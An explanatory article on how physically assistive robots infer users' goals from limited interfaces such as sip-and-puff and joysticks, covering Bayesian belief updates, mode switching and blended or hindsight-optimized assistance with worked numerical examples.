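# How assistive robots infer what their users want and act on it within safety limits

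## What must an assistive robot work out before it acts?

A physically assistive robot helps a person through physical interaction, such as bringing food to the mouth, fetching a cup from the next room or adding strength to a weak arm. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on these robots and found that most of the work concerns navigation, feeding, and picking things up and putting them down. Many of the people who could use one have paralysis or another severe motor impairment, from a spinal cord injury, a stroke, multiple sclerosis or cerebral palsy. Their impairment makes the robot hard to control, because a robot arm needs a steady stream of detailed instructions and the user may be able to supply only a puff of air, a tilt of the head or a faint signal from a forearm muscle. The robot therefore has to work out the missing instructions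 itself. Roboticists use the term shared autonomy when the user's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine the motion.

### Devices and interfaces

Wheelchair-mounted arms are common. Kinova's JACO, for example, has six joints and a gripper, and users can control it with their wheelchair's joystick. A mobile manipulator carries its arm on a wheeled base, so it can work beside a bed or in another room. Several companies have sold feeding robots, but Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, found only two products still on the market, Obi and Neater Eater, and attributed the limited uptake of commercial feeders to their fixed motions. FEAST is a research system with a general-purpose arm that can swap its feeding utensil for a drinking cup or a wiping tool. An exoskeleton, or wearable robot, moves the user's own limb.

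People steer assistive robots with whatever movement or signal they can still produce. A joystick suits someone with hand control. Other options include a head array, which is a set of switches around the headrest, and a sip-and-puff device, which is a straw with a pressure sensor. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) studies a sip-and-puff version in which four actions (hard sip, soft sip, hard puff, soft puff) have to cover both moving the robot and changing what the next breath will move. Some people use gaze trackers or speech recognition, though the latter works badly in a noisy room or during a dinner conversation.

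Muscle and brain signals need no visible movement, but they are noisy, carry little information per second and vary from person to person and day to day, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025). In a recent home trial, reported in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) fitted a 39-year-old man with fabric sleeves that held 128 electrodes on each forearm and picked up residual muscle activity when he tried to move. From the 256 channels, they chose only five gestures for the left arm, including rest, and three for the right. The software issued a command only when at least 6 of 11 successive readings agreed, which took roughly a quarter to half a second, and the researchers typically retrained it twice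 a day. The man used the system to fetch drinks, wipe surfaces and photograph his aquarium.

*Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) suggests that joysticks and sip-and-puff devices may still predominate because newer interfaces are awkward and need calibration. Neither works for everyone. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device. One of the eight participants with spinal cord injuries lacked the arm control to use the joystick, and another couldn't use the head array because of a neck brace.

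The sensor also doesn't always register what the user meant. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn a soft puff into a hard one. Gopinath and colleagues measured how often each person made such slips, then had software block or correct commands that it rated as very likely slips. With this help, ten people steering a simulated robot finished sooner and changed modes less often. *WAFFLE* (2025), which uses wearable sensors to time each bite, reports a different kind of misreading, in which the robot stopped when diners opened their mouths as the food approached. The designers reprogrammed the robot to complete its motion once it is within 5 centimetres of the mouth.

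### Degrees of freedom and modes

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which something can move. A robot hand has six, three for its position and three for its orientation, and the gripper adds a seventh. A two-axis joystick can control only two of these at a time. The usual remedy is modal control, which divides the degrees of freedom into groups, called modes, and lets the joystick control one group at a time. Someone using the robot to eat might slide the hand across the table in one mode, switch to another to lower it, and switch again to tilt the fork.

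A user who controls a robot with *d* degrees of freedom through *n* input axes needs at least *d*/*n* modes, rounded up. Controlling the position and orientation of the robot's hand takes six degrees of freedom, which means two modes with a three-axis joystick, three with a two-axis joystick and six with a one-axis sip-and-puff device. Adding the gripper raises those numbers to three, four and seven. The user also needs a separate signal to change modes. The man in *Independence in the Home* (2023), who has quadriplegia and does not speak, drove a mobile manipulator with head movements and changed modes with single, double, triple and long clicks of a mouse button.

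In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a JACO arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They also struggled to remember which mode the arm was in. Forgetting leads to what *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) calls a mode error, in which the user gives the right command in the wrong mode and gets an unwanted result.

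Herlant and colleagues measured how long mode changes take by having six able-bodied people dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Changing modes took 17.4% of the time. The participants averaged more than 100 changes in about half an hour and got no faster at them. They were all novices, so the figure may not hold for an experienced user with a disability and a different interface. The link between mode changes and difficulty may also be weaker among people who need the arm. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of mode changes and perceived difficulty among uninjured participants, but only 0.26 among those with spinal cord injuries. Still, one of the interviewed JACO users complained of the same problem after more than three years of practice.

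People also plan their movements around mode changes. When Herlant and colleagues added a delay of one or two seconds to each mode change in an online task, some participants took a longer route around an obstacle to avoid a tunnel that required more changes. A person's path therefore reflects the interface as well as the destination, which matters for any robot that infers intentions from movement.

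Software can change modes for the user. Herlant and colleagues did this by computing which mode would get the hand to its destination fastest. *LAMS* (Tao, 2025) used a large language model to choose the mode, and reported fewer manual changes in a study with ten participants. But the fastest mode depends on where the hand is going, so even this modest help requires some idea of what the user wants.

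### Goal, preference, ability and safety

The *goal* is what the user is trying to achieve, such as reaching a particular bite of food. Some feeding systems let people name a bite aloud. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, instead infer the goal from the joystick commands that the user gives anyway. They argue against asking the user because many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, and because earlier studies found that explicit communication made collaboration less effective. Argall, in *Information Extraction Under Communication Constraints with Assistive Robots*, defends the same choice on the grounds that people already know their interface and using it does not distract them from the task.

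Such commands are often ambiguous, and so is the robot's response. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a tissue and a cup that lie in the same direction. A user who sees the arm move that way cannot tell which object the robot has inferred, so the user keeps steering unnecessarily when the guess is right and finds out late when it is wrong.

A *preference* is how the user wants the goal achieved, including how fast, how close and with how much force. In their study with 21 people who need help with eating, Jenamani and colleagues heard that a button may work better than spoken commands while the user watches television, and that the arm should withdraw after each bite when the user eats with others. The goal in both situations is to give the user a bite of food. Nanavati and colleagues found that users often want to choose the goal and sometimes also want a say in how the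 robot achieves it, such as when it feeds them.

*Ability* is what the user can do unaided. Of two people who helped to develop FEAST, one has multiple sclerosis and prefers to lean forward for the bite. The other has a spinal cord injury with very limited head and neck movement, and needs the robot to place the food inside the mouth. A robot that mistook this need for an optional preference would leave the user unfed.

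In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe arm ability by functional range of motion, the set of joint positions a person can reach without assistance. A robot that knows this set can hold a sleeve where the wearer can still reach it, and let them do so. Liu and colleagues predict the set from standard scores that occupational therapists assign, so new users don't each need a motion-capture session. They trained the model on eleven people who wore resistance bands to simulate impairments, which an occupational therapist judged to be a close imitation of real ones. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026) estimates a similar range while the robot and person pass objects to each other. With either method, the measurement has to be repeated over time. Argall notes that ability changes with rehabilitation or the progress of a disease,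 and that the help a person wants can change within a day with pain or fatigue.

A robot can easily confuse a change in the user's goal with a change in their ability, because either can pull the user off the expected path. If a user's arm sinks inside a wearable robot, they may be reaching for something lower or may be too tired to hold the arm up. The robot gives unwanted help if it mistakes a new target for weakness, and withholds needed help if it makes the opposite mistake. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses a different signal to detect each change. It treats a lasting push against the robot's assistance as evidence of a new target, and a mismatch between muscle activity and the torque that the arm produces as evidence of changed strength. The controller computes roughly what share of the total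 evidence points to a new target, and uses that share to decide how far to revise its estimates of the target and the user's strength.

Nine healthy participants tried it at three target heights and under three loads. The average tracking error was 0.017 radians, compared with 0.041 when the controller estimated both quantities without weighing the evidence this way. The study used added weight and deliberate fatigue to simulate impairment. It is not yet known whether the signals separate as well after a stroke, which can disturb muscle activity itself.

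The robot must also know *which actions are safe*. Nanavati and colleagues note that the results of a feeding failure can include choking and cuts. Which actions are safe can change from moment to moment. A participant in the FEAST study pointed out that when they turn to look at something, the robot should not keep feeding towards that position. Safety also depends on what the sensors cover. During the home trial by Yang and colleagues, a laser scanner slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but the arm had no comparable safeguard. The user watched the arm through cameras, and a researcher stayed nearby to stop it. The term *safe set* therefore means only the robot states, or options, that satisfy every *stated* safety limit, so it can include some that are unsafe because of a hazard nobody wrote down.

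### The decision in one formula

Javdani and colleagues treat shared autonomy as a search for the action with the lowest expected cost when the goal is unknown. With preferences and a safety restriction added, the problem becomes

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(x)}\;\sum_{g,\theta} b(g,\theta)\,Q_{g,\theta}(x,u,a).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the present state: where the arm, the food, any obstacles and the user are.
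- $u$ is the command that the user is giving now.
- $a$ is an action open to the robot, such as a small movement of the hand, and $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ contains the actions that keep the robot in the safe set when it starts from $x$.
- $g$ is a possible goal and $\theta$ a possible preference.
- $b(g,\theta)$ is the *belief*, the probability that the robot assigns to that goal and preference together. Over all combinations the probabilities add up to 1.
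- $Q_{g,\theta}(x,u,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now plus the *cost-to-go* afterwards, for a user with goal $g$ and preference $\theta$. The cost-to-go is the total cost expected from a given state until the user reaches the goal. Cost can count seconds, effort, or departures from the manner the user likes.

The sum weights each cost by its probability, giving the expected cost of an action. "Arg min" selects the action with the smallest expected cost, which is written $a^{*}$.

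The user's ability has no symbol of its own because it affects the values of the others. If the robot holds the food where the user cannot reach it, the cost-to-go is very high because the user never eats the bite. When the user's ability is uncertain, designers can add it to the robot's belief as another variable.

Safety is a hard restriction rather than a term in the sum because a large enough saving of time could outweigh a collision penalty. The restriction prevents that trade, but it leaves the formula without an answer when no safe action exists. The sum also simplifies the problem by scoring each action as if the robot were going to learn the goal immediately afterwards. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the exact problem is too hard to solve.

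The robot's belief about the user's goal comes from a *user model*, a formula for how likely a user with a given goal is to issue each command. Given the user's commands, Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each goal. One way to keep the robot in the safe set is a *safety filter*, a program that changes a command as little as possible to do so. How much of the motion the robot should decide is a separate choice, and users have different preferences.

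### A fork and two bites

A small example illustrates the symbols. A table is seen from above, with distances in centimetres, the first coordinate running to the right and the second running forward. A robot arm holds a fork with its tip at (0, 0). One bite of food is ahead and to the left, at (−10, 30), and another is ahead and to the right, at (10, 30). The user has a two-axis joystick in the mode that slides the fork across the table, so height and tilt can be ignored. The table is otherwise empty in the basic version, but some versions add a glass, a circle of radius 4 centred at (0, 15).

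The goal $g$ is then either the left bite or the right one. The preference $\theta$ might be the fork's speed or how much room it should leave around the glass. When the glass is on the table, the safe set excludes every tip position inside the circle. A push straight ahead on the joystick fits both bites equally well, and when the glass is present, it also points directly at the glass.

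## How does the robot infer the user's goal from a few commands?

A single push on the joystick rarely shows which bite of food a user wants, because people steer imprecisely and several bites may lie in roughly the same direction. The robot therefore updates its belief about the goal after every command, using its user model to estimate how well the command fits each possible goal.

### A noisily rational user

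The most common model assumes that people tend to send commands that bring them closer to their goal, and that they send a bad command less often the worse it is. Roboticists call such a user *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. In symbols, a user with goal $g$ in state $x$ sends command $u$ with probability

$$P(u\mid x,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,r_g(x,u)\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(\beta\,r_g(x,u')\big)}.$$

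Here $r_g(x,u)$ is the reward of command $u$, which measures how much the command helps a user with goal $g$. The denominator sums over every command $u'$ the user could have sent, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta \ge 0$ is called the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta=0$ the user picks commands at random, and when $\beta$ is large the user almost always picks the one with the highest reward.

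Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so designers can build the user model from the same costs that the robot uses to choose its own actions. Javdani and colleagues did this, starting from a 2008 result by Ziebart and colleagues. Javdani's group had noticed that people move quickly while far from an object and slow down to line up the hand, so they made the cost per moment constant far from the target and had it fall steadily to zero over the last stretch. This cost is simple enough for the robot to update its motion and its belief about the user's goal 50 times a second.

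Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the robot's existing belief, $b(g)$. The probability that the user has goal $g$ *and* sends $u$ is the product $P(u\mid x,g)\,b(g)$. Once the robot has observed $u$, every case in which the user sends something else drops out, and the products that remain must be rescaled to add up to 1:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g)=\frac{P(u\mid x,g)\,b(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u\mid x,g')\,b(g')}.$$

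The robot starts from this new belief when it interprets the next command. With only two goals, the calculation is easier in odds, because the new odds are just the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Recent systems still use this update. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) applies it at every time step. The more closely the user's command resembles what the robot would do for a goal, the higher the likelihood that goal receives.

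### One push of the joystick

In the fork example without the glass, suppose that the joystick has eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and that the robot starts by giving each bite a 50% probability of being the one the user wants. Let the reward be how many centimetres closer to the bite the fork gets for each centimetre it moves, so that a push straight at a bite scores 1 and a push directly away from it scores −1. Let $\beta$ be 2.

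A push 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead scores 0.89 for the left bite and 0.45 for the right one. Multiplying by 2 and taking exponentials gives 5.98 and 2.45. The layout is symmetrical, so both goals have the same denominator, 18.24, and the likelihoods are 33% and 13%. Their ratio is about 2.4 to 1, which corresponds to a 71% belief in the left bite.

| Push | Reward if the goal is left | Reward if the goal is right | Likelihood if left | Likelihood if right | Belief in the left bite afterwards |
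|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.95 | 0.95 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| Ahead and left | 0.89 | 0.45 | 33% | 13% | 71% |
| Left | 0.32 | −0.32 | 10% | 3% | 78% |
| Back and left | −0.45 | −0.89 | 2% | 1% | 71% |
| Straight back | −0.95 | −0.95 | 1% | 1% | 50% |

Pushes to the right have the same effect in favor of the other bite. Only the sideways part of a push helps the robot distinguish between these two bites, so pushing straight ahead, the most efficient command, gives it no evidence about the goal. A push directly left gives the best evidence available but makes much less progress.

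If the fork has barely moved, a second push ahead and to the left multiplies the odds by 2.4 again, which raises the belief to 86%. A third push raises it to 94%.

The robot's inference depends heavily on $\beta$. After the same single push, its belief that the user wants the left bite is 56% if $\beta$ is 0.5, 61% if it is 1, 90% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 10. In this symmetrical layout, doubling $\beta$ changes the odds exactly as much as repeating the push would. If the designer picks a high value, the robot needs very few commands to become confident, and one accidental push can send it towards the wrong bite.

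The result also depends on the robot's starting belief. If the robot had initially given the left bite only a 20% chance, perhaps because the user had been avoiding that food, the same push at $\beta=2$ would raise that chance to just 38%.

### Why the robot must not count its own motion

Once the robot starts to help, the fork's path reflects the robot's decisions as well as the user's. Many earlier methods inferred the goal from the hand's starting and current positions, ignoring the commands in between. This is sound when the user alone drives the arm, but Javdani and colleagues point out that it creates positive feedback when the robot assists, making the robot more confident in whichever goal it had already inferred.

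The fork example shows how fast this happens. After one push ahead and to the left, the robot's belief that the user wants the left bite is 71%. Suppose the user then lets go and the robot moves the fork straight towards that bite. This motion scores 1.0 for the left bite and 0.8 for the right one. If the robot treats it as a command from the user, the odds in favour of the left bite grow by a factor of about 1.5 with each step. After five steps the belief is about 95%, although the user has supplied no new information. If the push was a slip and the user wanted the right bite, correcting the robot would now take more input than it would have right after the push.

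The remedy is to multiply together only the likelihoods of the user's own commands:

$$P(u_0,\dots,u_t\mid g)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}P(u_k\mid x_k,g).$$

The inference still uses $x_k$, the state in which the user gave each command, to account for the robot's movement, because a push to the left means something different once the fork has passed the left bite.

The robot still has some influence under this rule. Javdani and colleagues assume that users steer as if there were no assistance, but someone who sees the fork heading the right way may stop pushing. When that happens, their robot leaves its belief unchanged. Gopinath and Argall (2020) argued in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* that the belief should gradually return towards equal probabilities, since people with limited interfaces often pause to rest or change modes and old evidence becomes less reliable.

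In 500 simulated runs with changing goals, their method identified the current goal 87.46% of the time, compared with 87.43% for an ordinary Bayesian update that allowed for such changes and 59.15% for a method based on distance travelled. The researchers excluded the silent periods from these figures, so the reason for letting belief fade is still their argument about stale evidence.

### Commands the interface distorts

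The basic model assumes that the robot receives the command the user meant to send. Gopinath and colleagues, whose sip-and-puff study measured each person's slips, dropped that assumption by splitting a command into stages. The user wants an action $a$, such as changing mode, and chooses a breath $\phi_i$ to produce it. The sensor then registers a breath $\phi_m$, which may be different. The probability of each action, given the breath that the sensor registered, is

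$$P(a\mid\phi_m)\;\propto\;P(a)\sum_{\phi_i}P(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)\,P(\phi_i\mid a).$$

The researchers personalised the formula with two short tests. To estimate $P(\phi_i\mid a)$, which reflects how well the person remembers the controls, they showed the person an action and asked for the matching breath. To estimate $P(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)$, they asked for a particular breath, such as a soft puff, and recorded what the sensor registered. The software overrode a command only when the inferred breath differed from the measured one and the remaining uncertainty was low.

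The same idea makes the fork robot more cautious. If one push in five registers in a random direction, a push ahead and to the left favors the left bite by 2.2 to 1, down from 2.4 to 1.

Gopinath and colleagues reported that people were faster than with no help when the software corrected suspect commands, but slower when it only blocked them. The simulated robot had three modes arranged in a loop, so two changes in the wrong direction reached the same mode as one in the right direction, and the blocking software kept people from taking that longer route. Correction also raised the share of trials that people finished within the 50-second limit and lowered their workload ratings.

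However, the task was favourable because participants followed predefined paths, so the best next action was always known. At a real table, the software would have to infer both the user's goal and any mistaken commands from the same few breaths. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit was also smaller when users were confused about which breath did what.

### Joystick mappings that feel wrong

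A robot can receive a command accurately and still infer the wrong goal if it interprets the command differently from how the user meant it. For example, someone sitting at the side of the table might push the stick away from their body to move the fork to the robot's left. If the robot interprets this as "straight ahead", the command doesn't help it infer which bite they want. Such mismatches are more likely with newer controllers, which use a learned mapping to let two joystick axes drive all of an arm's joints. The mapping changes with the situation, so the same push may carry a cup at one moment and tip it the next.

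In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) had the robot make a small movement and asked the user to show which joystick input they would have expected to cause it. A neural network then learned to translate the user's inputs into those the controller required.

A handful of answers can't cover every position of the arm, so the researchers added three expectations that most people share. Pushing twice as far should move the hand twice as far, pushing the opposite way should undo a movement, and the same push should have a similar effect in nearby positions. Training penalized the network for violating any of these, including in positions the user had never been asked about.

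In simulations with 10 to 20 answers per task, networks trained with at least one of these expectations performed about twice as well as a network trained on the answers alone. Ten volunteers with an average age of 24 also tried the method on a seven-joint arm. They answered 7 questions before steering around an obstacle, 10 before pouring and 30 before a task that combined reaching and pouring. With all three expectations, they finished sooner, took shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements. Without them, some people got stuck because no joystick input moved the arm in the direction they wanted.

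Thirty questions is a lot for someone who tires easily. The robot chose its questions at random, and the researchers expected that it would need fewer if it chose more informative ones.

### Imprecise steering and limited ability

People also differ in how precisely they steer, so no single value of $\beta$ fits everyone. In the fork example, a user who wants the left bite pushes somewhat to the right 17% of the time if their $\beta$ is 2, and 32% of the time if it is 0.5. If the robot assumes a value of 2 for the second user, one such push raises the probability it assigns to the wrong bite from 50% to at least 71%, when 56% to 58% would be justified. If it assumes 0.5 for the first user, it responds slowly because it needs four pushes when one would be enough.

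A robot can estimate $\beta$ from practice runs in which it knows the goal, or include $\beta$ in its belief as another unknown. Either estimate may need revising as the user tires. A low $\beta$ treats every imperfect command as random, but many people with motor impairments deviate in a consistent way because they cannot make certain movements.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, addressed this by changing the denominator of the user model. In their setting, the user demonstrates a whole task, and the *choice set* contains the demonstrations that user could physically give. In their example, a user tries to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even the user's best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. The robot has to decide whether the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup or pour it out.

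The choice set can change which goal the robot infers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the possible demonstrations spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee, that the reward is the fraction kept or the fraction spilled, depending on the user's goal, and that $\beta$ is 2. If the robot assumes that the user could have given any of the five, a 75% spill has a likelihood of 10% from someone who wants to keep the coffee and 26% from someone who wants to pour it out. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 73% sure that the user wants a spill. If it assumes that the user could only have managed 75% or 100%, the likelihoods become 62% and 38%, and the robot correctly favours keeping the coffee.

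The robot will never know the choice set exactly, so it matters whether it overestimates or underestimates what the user can do. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, with a perfectly rational user, a robot that overestimates the user's abilities can become certain of the wrong wish. At worst, underestimating them leaves its belief unchanged, because if the robot thinks the user had no alternatives, the demonstration is equally likely under every wish. They found the same pattern in four simulated tasks with users of varying rationality, where overestimating made the robot overconfident and underestimating made it cautious.

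Waiting for the user to reveal the choice set takes too long. With $\beta=5$ and only two possible demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the worse one will appear in 50 attempts. The method therefore generates alternatives by adding small random deviations to the user's demonstration, using fewer joystick inputs, or holding the inputs steadier. This assumes that anyone who gave the original demonstration could also have given these simpler ones.

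Ten students tested the method by giving three to five joystick demonstrations of each of three tasks. It estimated what they wanted more accurately than a method that assumed they could give any demonstration, and they rated its behaviour higher. The researchers had simulated the students' limitations, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved sideways. Researchers still need to test whether the altered demonstrations resemble what a person with a tremor or a weak shoulder could do.

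### Choosing a mode that reveals the goal

The robot can also get better evidence by choosing the control mode. Suppose the fork's user has a one-axis interface, with one mode for moving forward and back and another for moving left and right. No command in the forward mode can help the robot tell which of the two bites the user wants, but a single command in the sideways mode raises its belief in one of them from 50% to 78% at $\beta=2$. A robot that is unsure of the goal therefore has a reason to select the sideways mode, even though the food is mostly ahead.

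Gopinath and Argall automated the choice of control mode. For each direction in which the hand can move or turn, their software simulates a short motion and calculates the resulting probability of each possible goal. It scores the result by how high the top probability is, how far it is above the second highest, how widely the probabilities spread and how fast they would continue to separate. It then adds up the scores within each mode and switches to the mode with the highest total, leaving the user to decide where to move.

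Eight people tried this with a six-jointed arm, using a joystick with five modes and a head array with seven. They used the arm either to reach for one of five objects or to pour from a cup and then put it down. They could press a button to request the most informative mode. With the head array, this option significantly reduced total button presses. With the joystick, people changed modes manually less often, but their requests for help cancelled out the reduction.

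The other results were less encouraging. Completion times did not differ significantly, and people succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the option, compared with 94 of 96 without it. The robot's share of control rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, which could be due to chance. Some participants immediately switched out of the mode the software had chosen. The mode that best reveals a goal may not be the one the user needs next, so the method makes most sense early in a task. Participants tended to ask for it then.

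### Finding the goals with a camera

The inference described so far assumes a list of possible goals. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on that list, so if the user wants something else, the robot will grow confident in a wrong goal. In older systems, the designer usually wrote the list in advance.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built the list of possible goals using a camera on the robot's wrist. "Zero-shot" means that their system, VOSA, needs no demonstrations or training for the particular scene. It removes the table from the three-dimensional image, uses an object detector to count the items and groups the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. VOSA then scores each goal without Bayes' rule, giving a weight of 0.3 to how well the user's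 command matches the direction of the goal and 0.7 to how close the hand is to it. The score depends only on the present moment, so earlier commands affect it only by having moved the hand.

Eighteen people from a university campus compared VOSA with manual control and with an otherwise identical system that had a fixed list of goals. When the list was complete, VOSA came within 10.5% of that system's completion time and was faster than manual control. In another task, the researchers put the target behind two other objects and left it off the list. The fixed-list robot kept pulling towards the objects on its list, and people did much worse than with manual control. One of them said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody preferred that system for the task, while 38% preferred manual control. Users could overcome the robot only because it never had more than 80% of the control.

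VOSA did not significantly outperform the fixed list when objects moved during a shelving task. In every task, the researchers gave VOSA the locations where objects could be put down. Three of the 18 participants preferred manual control throughout.

A robot that has a list of nearby objects must still infer what the user wants to do with them. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta towards a cooking pot and a laptop. The user almost certainly wants to pour the pasta into the pot, even if the laptop is nearer. Casper gets this kind of common sense from a vision-language model, which is software trained on images and text. In one call, the model lists plausible pairs of an action and an object. In another, it examines recent camera images, marked to show how the gripper has moved, and picks the most likely pair. Casper makes several of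 these calls in parallel and offers help only if enough of them agree. The user accepts or rejects the offer with a key press. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper on a two-armed mobile robot for tasks with two to five steps. Its success rates, alongside those of the alternatives, were:

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
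|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 seconds |
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256.0 seconds |
| Bayesian inference | 45.0% | 253.1 seconds |
| Nearest goal | 40.3% | 248.0 seconds |

The Bayesian method in this comparison used only the distance from the gripper to each object. A version that also used joystick commands and a noisily rational user model had similar average accuracy on recorded data, so leaving out the commands probably does not explain the gap. Both versions lacked a sensible starting belief. Casper's common sense plays a similar role to the prior in the fork example, where lowering the probability of the left bite to 20% was enough to outweigh a push towards it. But Casper needs a lot of steering first. Its accuracy kept improving until the model had about 100 time steps of movement to examine, which takes considerable effort for someone using sips and puffs.

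Several systems from 2026 connect such models to robots in other ways:

- *I See What You Want* (2026) trains a model to describe both the user's current action and the larger task from the camera history. The description of the task then becomes the instruction for a robot that takes over.
- Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, take the goal from a spoken request. The robot makes the large movements and asks for joystick corrections when it has to touch something.
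- *Intent at a Glance* (2026) infers the task from where the user looks. Its system outperformed a control panel operated by gaze, but the healthy participants did not prefer it, and the models still struggled with the fine detail of movement.

A robot can also combine common sense with Bayes' rule. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the update described above but uses a language model to revise the list of goals as the scene changes. After the user opens an oven, for example, the model might add "put food in the oven". The language model runs more slowly than the motion controller and receives a record of which goals the user has completed or rejected. Between its revisions, each joystick command raises the probability of the goals it fits. If the commands fit none of the listed goals, the robot returns full control to the user. In a study with 12 participants,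 people spent less time steering and were more satisfied than with earlier shared-autonomy methods.

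## How should the robot help before it is sure of the goal?

After one push ahead and to the left, the fork robot gives the left bite a probability of 71%. It could wait for more evidence before helping, or it could start moving in a way that helps whichever bite the user wants, and designers have built both kinds of robot.

### Waiting for a confident guess

Most early shared-autonomy systems hold back. Javdani and colleagues call this approach *predict-then-act*. The robot picks the most likely goal, works out how it would reach that goal by itself, and adds its own command to the user's once it is confident enough. The usual way to combine the two is blending, which Farhadi and colleagues write as a weighted average:

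$$a=\alpha\,a_R+(1-\alpha)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the user's command, $a_R$ is the robot's proposed command and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, which ranges from 0 (full user control) to 1 (full robot control). In most systems $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence.

Designers measure confidence in different ways. Javdani and colleagues tested a blending method, published by Dragan and Srinivasa in 2013, that sets confidence to $\max(0,\,1-d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest target and $D$ is a cut-off distance. If $D$ were 20 centimetres in the fork example, a user pushing straight ahead would get no help for the first 12.7 centimetres.

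Fu and colleagues base the robot's share of control on the belief itself. The share stays at 0 until one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then becomes 0.1, which is low enough for the user to override the robot at any time. Under that rule, the fork's user would have to push ahead and to the left twice before getting any help. Fu and colleagues also cap every goal's probability at 0.95, so that a few new commands can still reverse a wrong inference.

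Waiting works well when there are few goals and they are far apart, because the robot becomes confident early. It also lets the robot plan one efficient motion to a settled target. Javdani and colleagues had people wrap gifts beside a robot that stamped the boxes. The results for total time were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a faster motion planner once it had made a prediction.

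On a cluttered table, though, the user may have nearly reached the object before the robot can tell from their commands which one they want, leaving little to help with. Blending can also cause a collision by averaging two sensible commands.

A more flexible rule for setting the robot's share of control may help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a neural network to set this share from the probabilities of all the goals. If the most likely goal has a 60% probability, the share can therefore depend on whether the other 40% is mostly on one goal or spread across many. The network still has to blend the user's command with a single command from the robot.

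### Helping with every goal at once

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) dropped the requirement that the robot pick one goal. They treated assistance as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which something important is hidden and the decision-maker has only a belief about it. In this case, the user's goal is hidden, and the robot updates its belief about the goal after each command from the user.

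Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule that tells the robot what to do in every situation, and let $V^{\pi}_g(x)$ be the cost-to-go from state $x$ if the user's goal is $g$ and the robot follows that policy. The lowest expected cost the robot can achieve is

$$V^{*}(b)=\min_{\pi}\sum_g b(g)\,V^{\pi}_g(x).$$

The minimum is outside the sum because the robot must choose one policy without knowing the true goal. That policy must also account for everything the robot might learn from later commands. Since positions and movements are continuous, there are too many possible beliefs to work through, so an exact solution is generally infeasible.

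*Hindsight optimization* gets around this by exchanging the minimum and the expectation:

$$V^{\text{HS}}(b)=\sum_g b(g)\,\min_{\pi}V^{\pi}_g(x)=\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(x).$$

The robot can plan as though it were about to find out what the user wants, using the best policy for each goal. It computes the cost-to-go $V_g(x)$ for each goal separately and averages the results. This average is never higher than the true cost, because the best policy for a goal does at least as well on that goal as a compromise between goals does.

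The fork example shows how large the difference can be. Each bite is 31.6 centimetres away, so the hindsight estimate is 31.6 centimetres of travel. A robot that received no more commands and had to try one bite and then the other would travel 41.6 centimetres on average, because half the time its first choice would be wrong and it would have to go another 20 centimetres. A robot that keeps receiving commands would travel a distance somewhere between the two.

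To choose an action, the robot applies the same average to the cost of each action it could take now:

$$Q^{\text{HS}}(b,u,a)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a).$$

Adding preferences and a safety restriction to this sum gives the general formula for the robot's decision.

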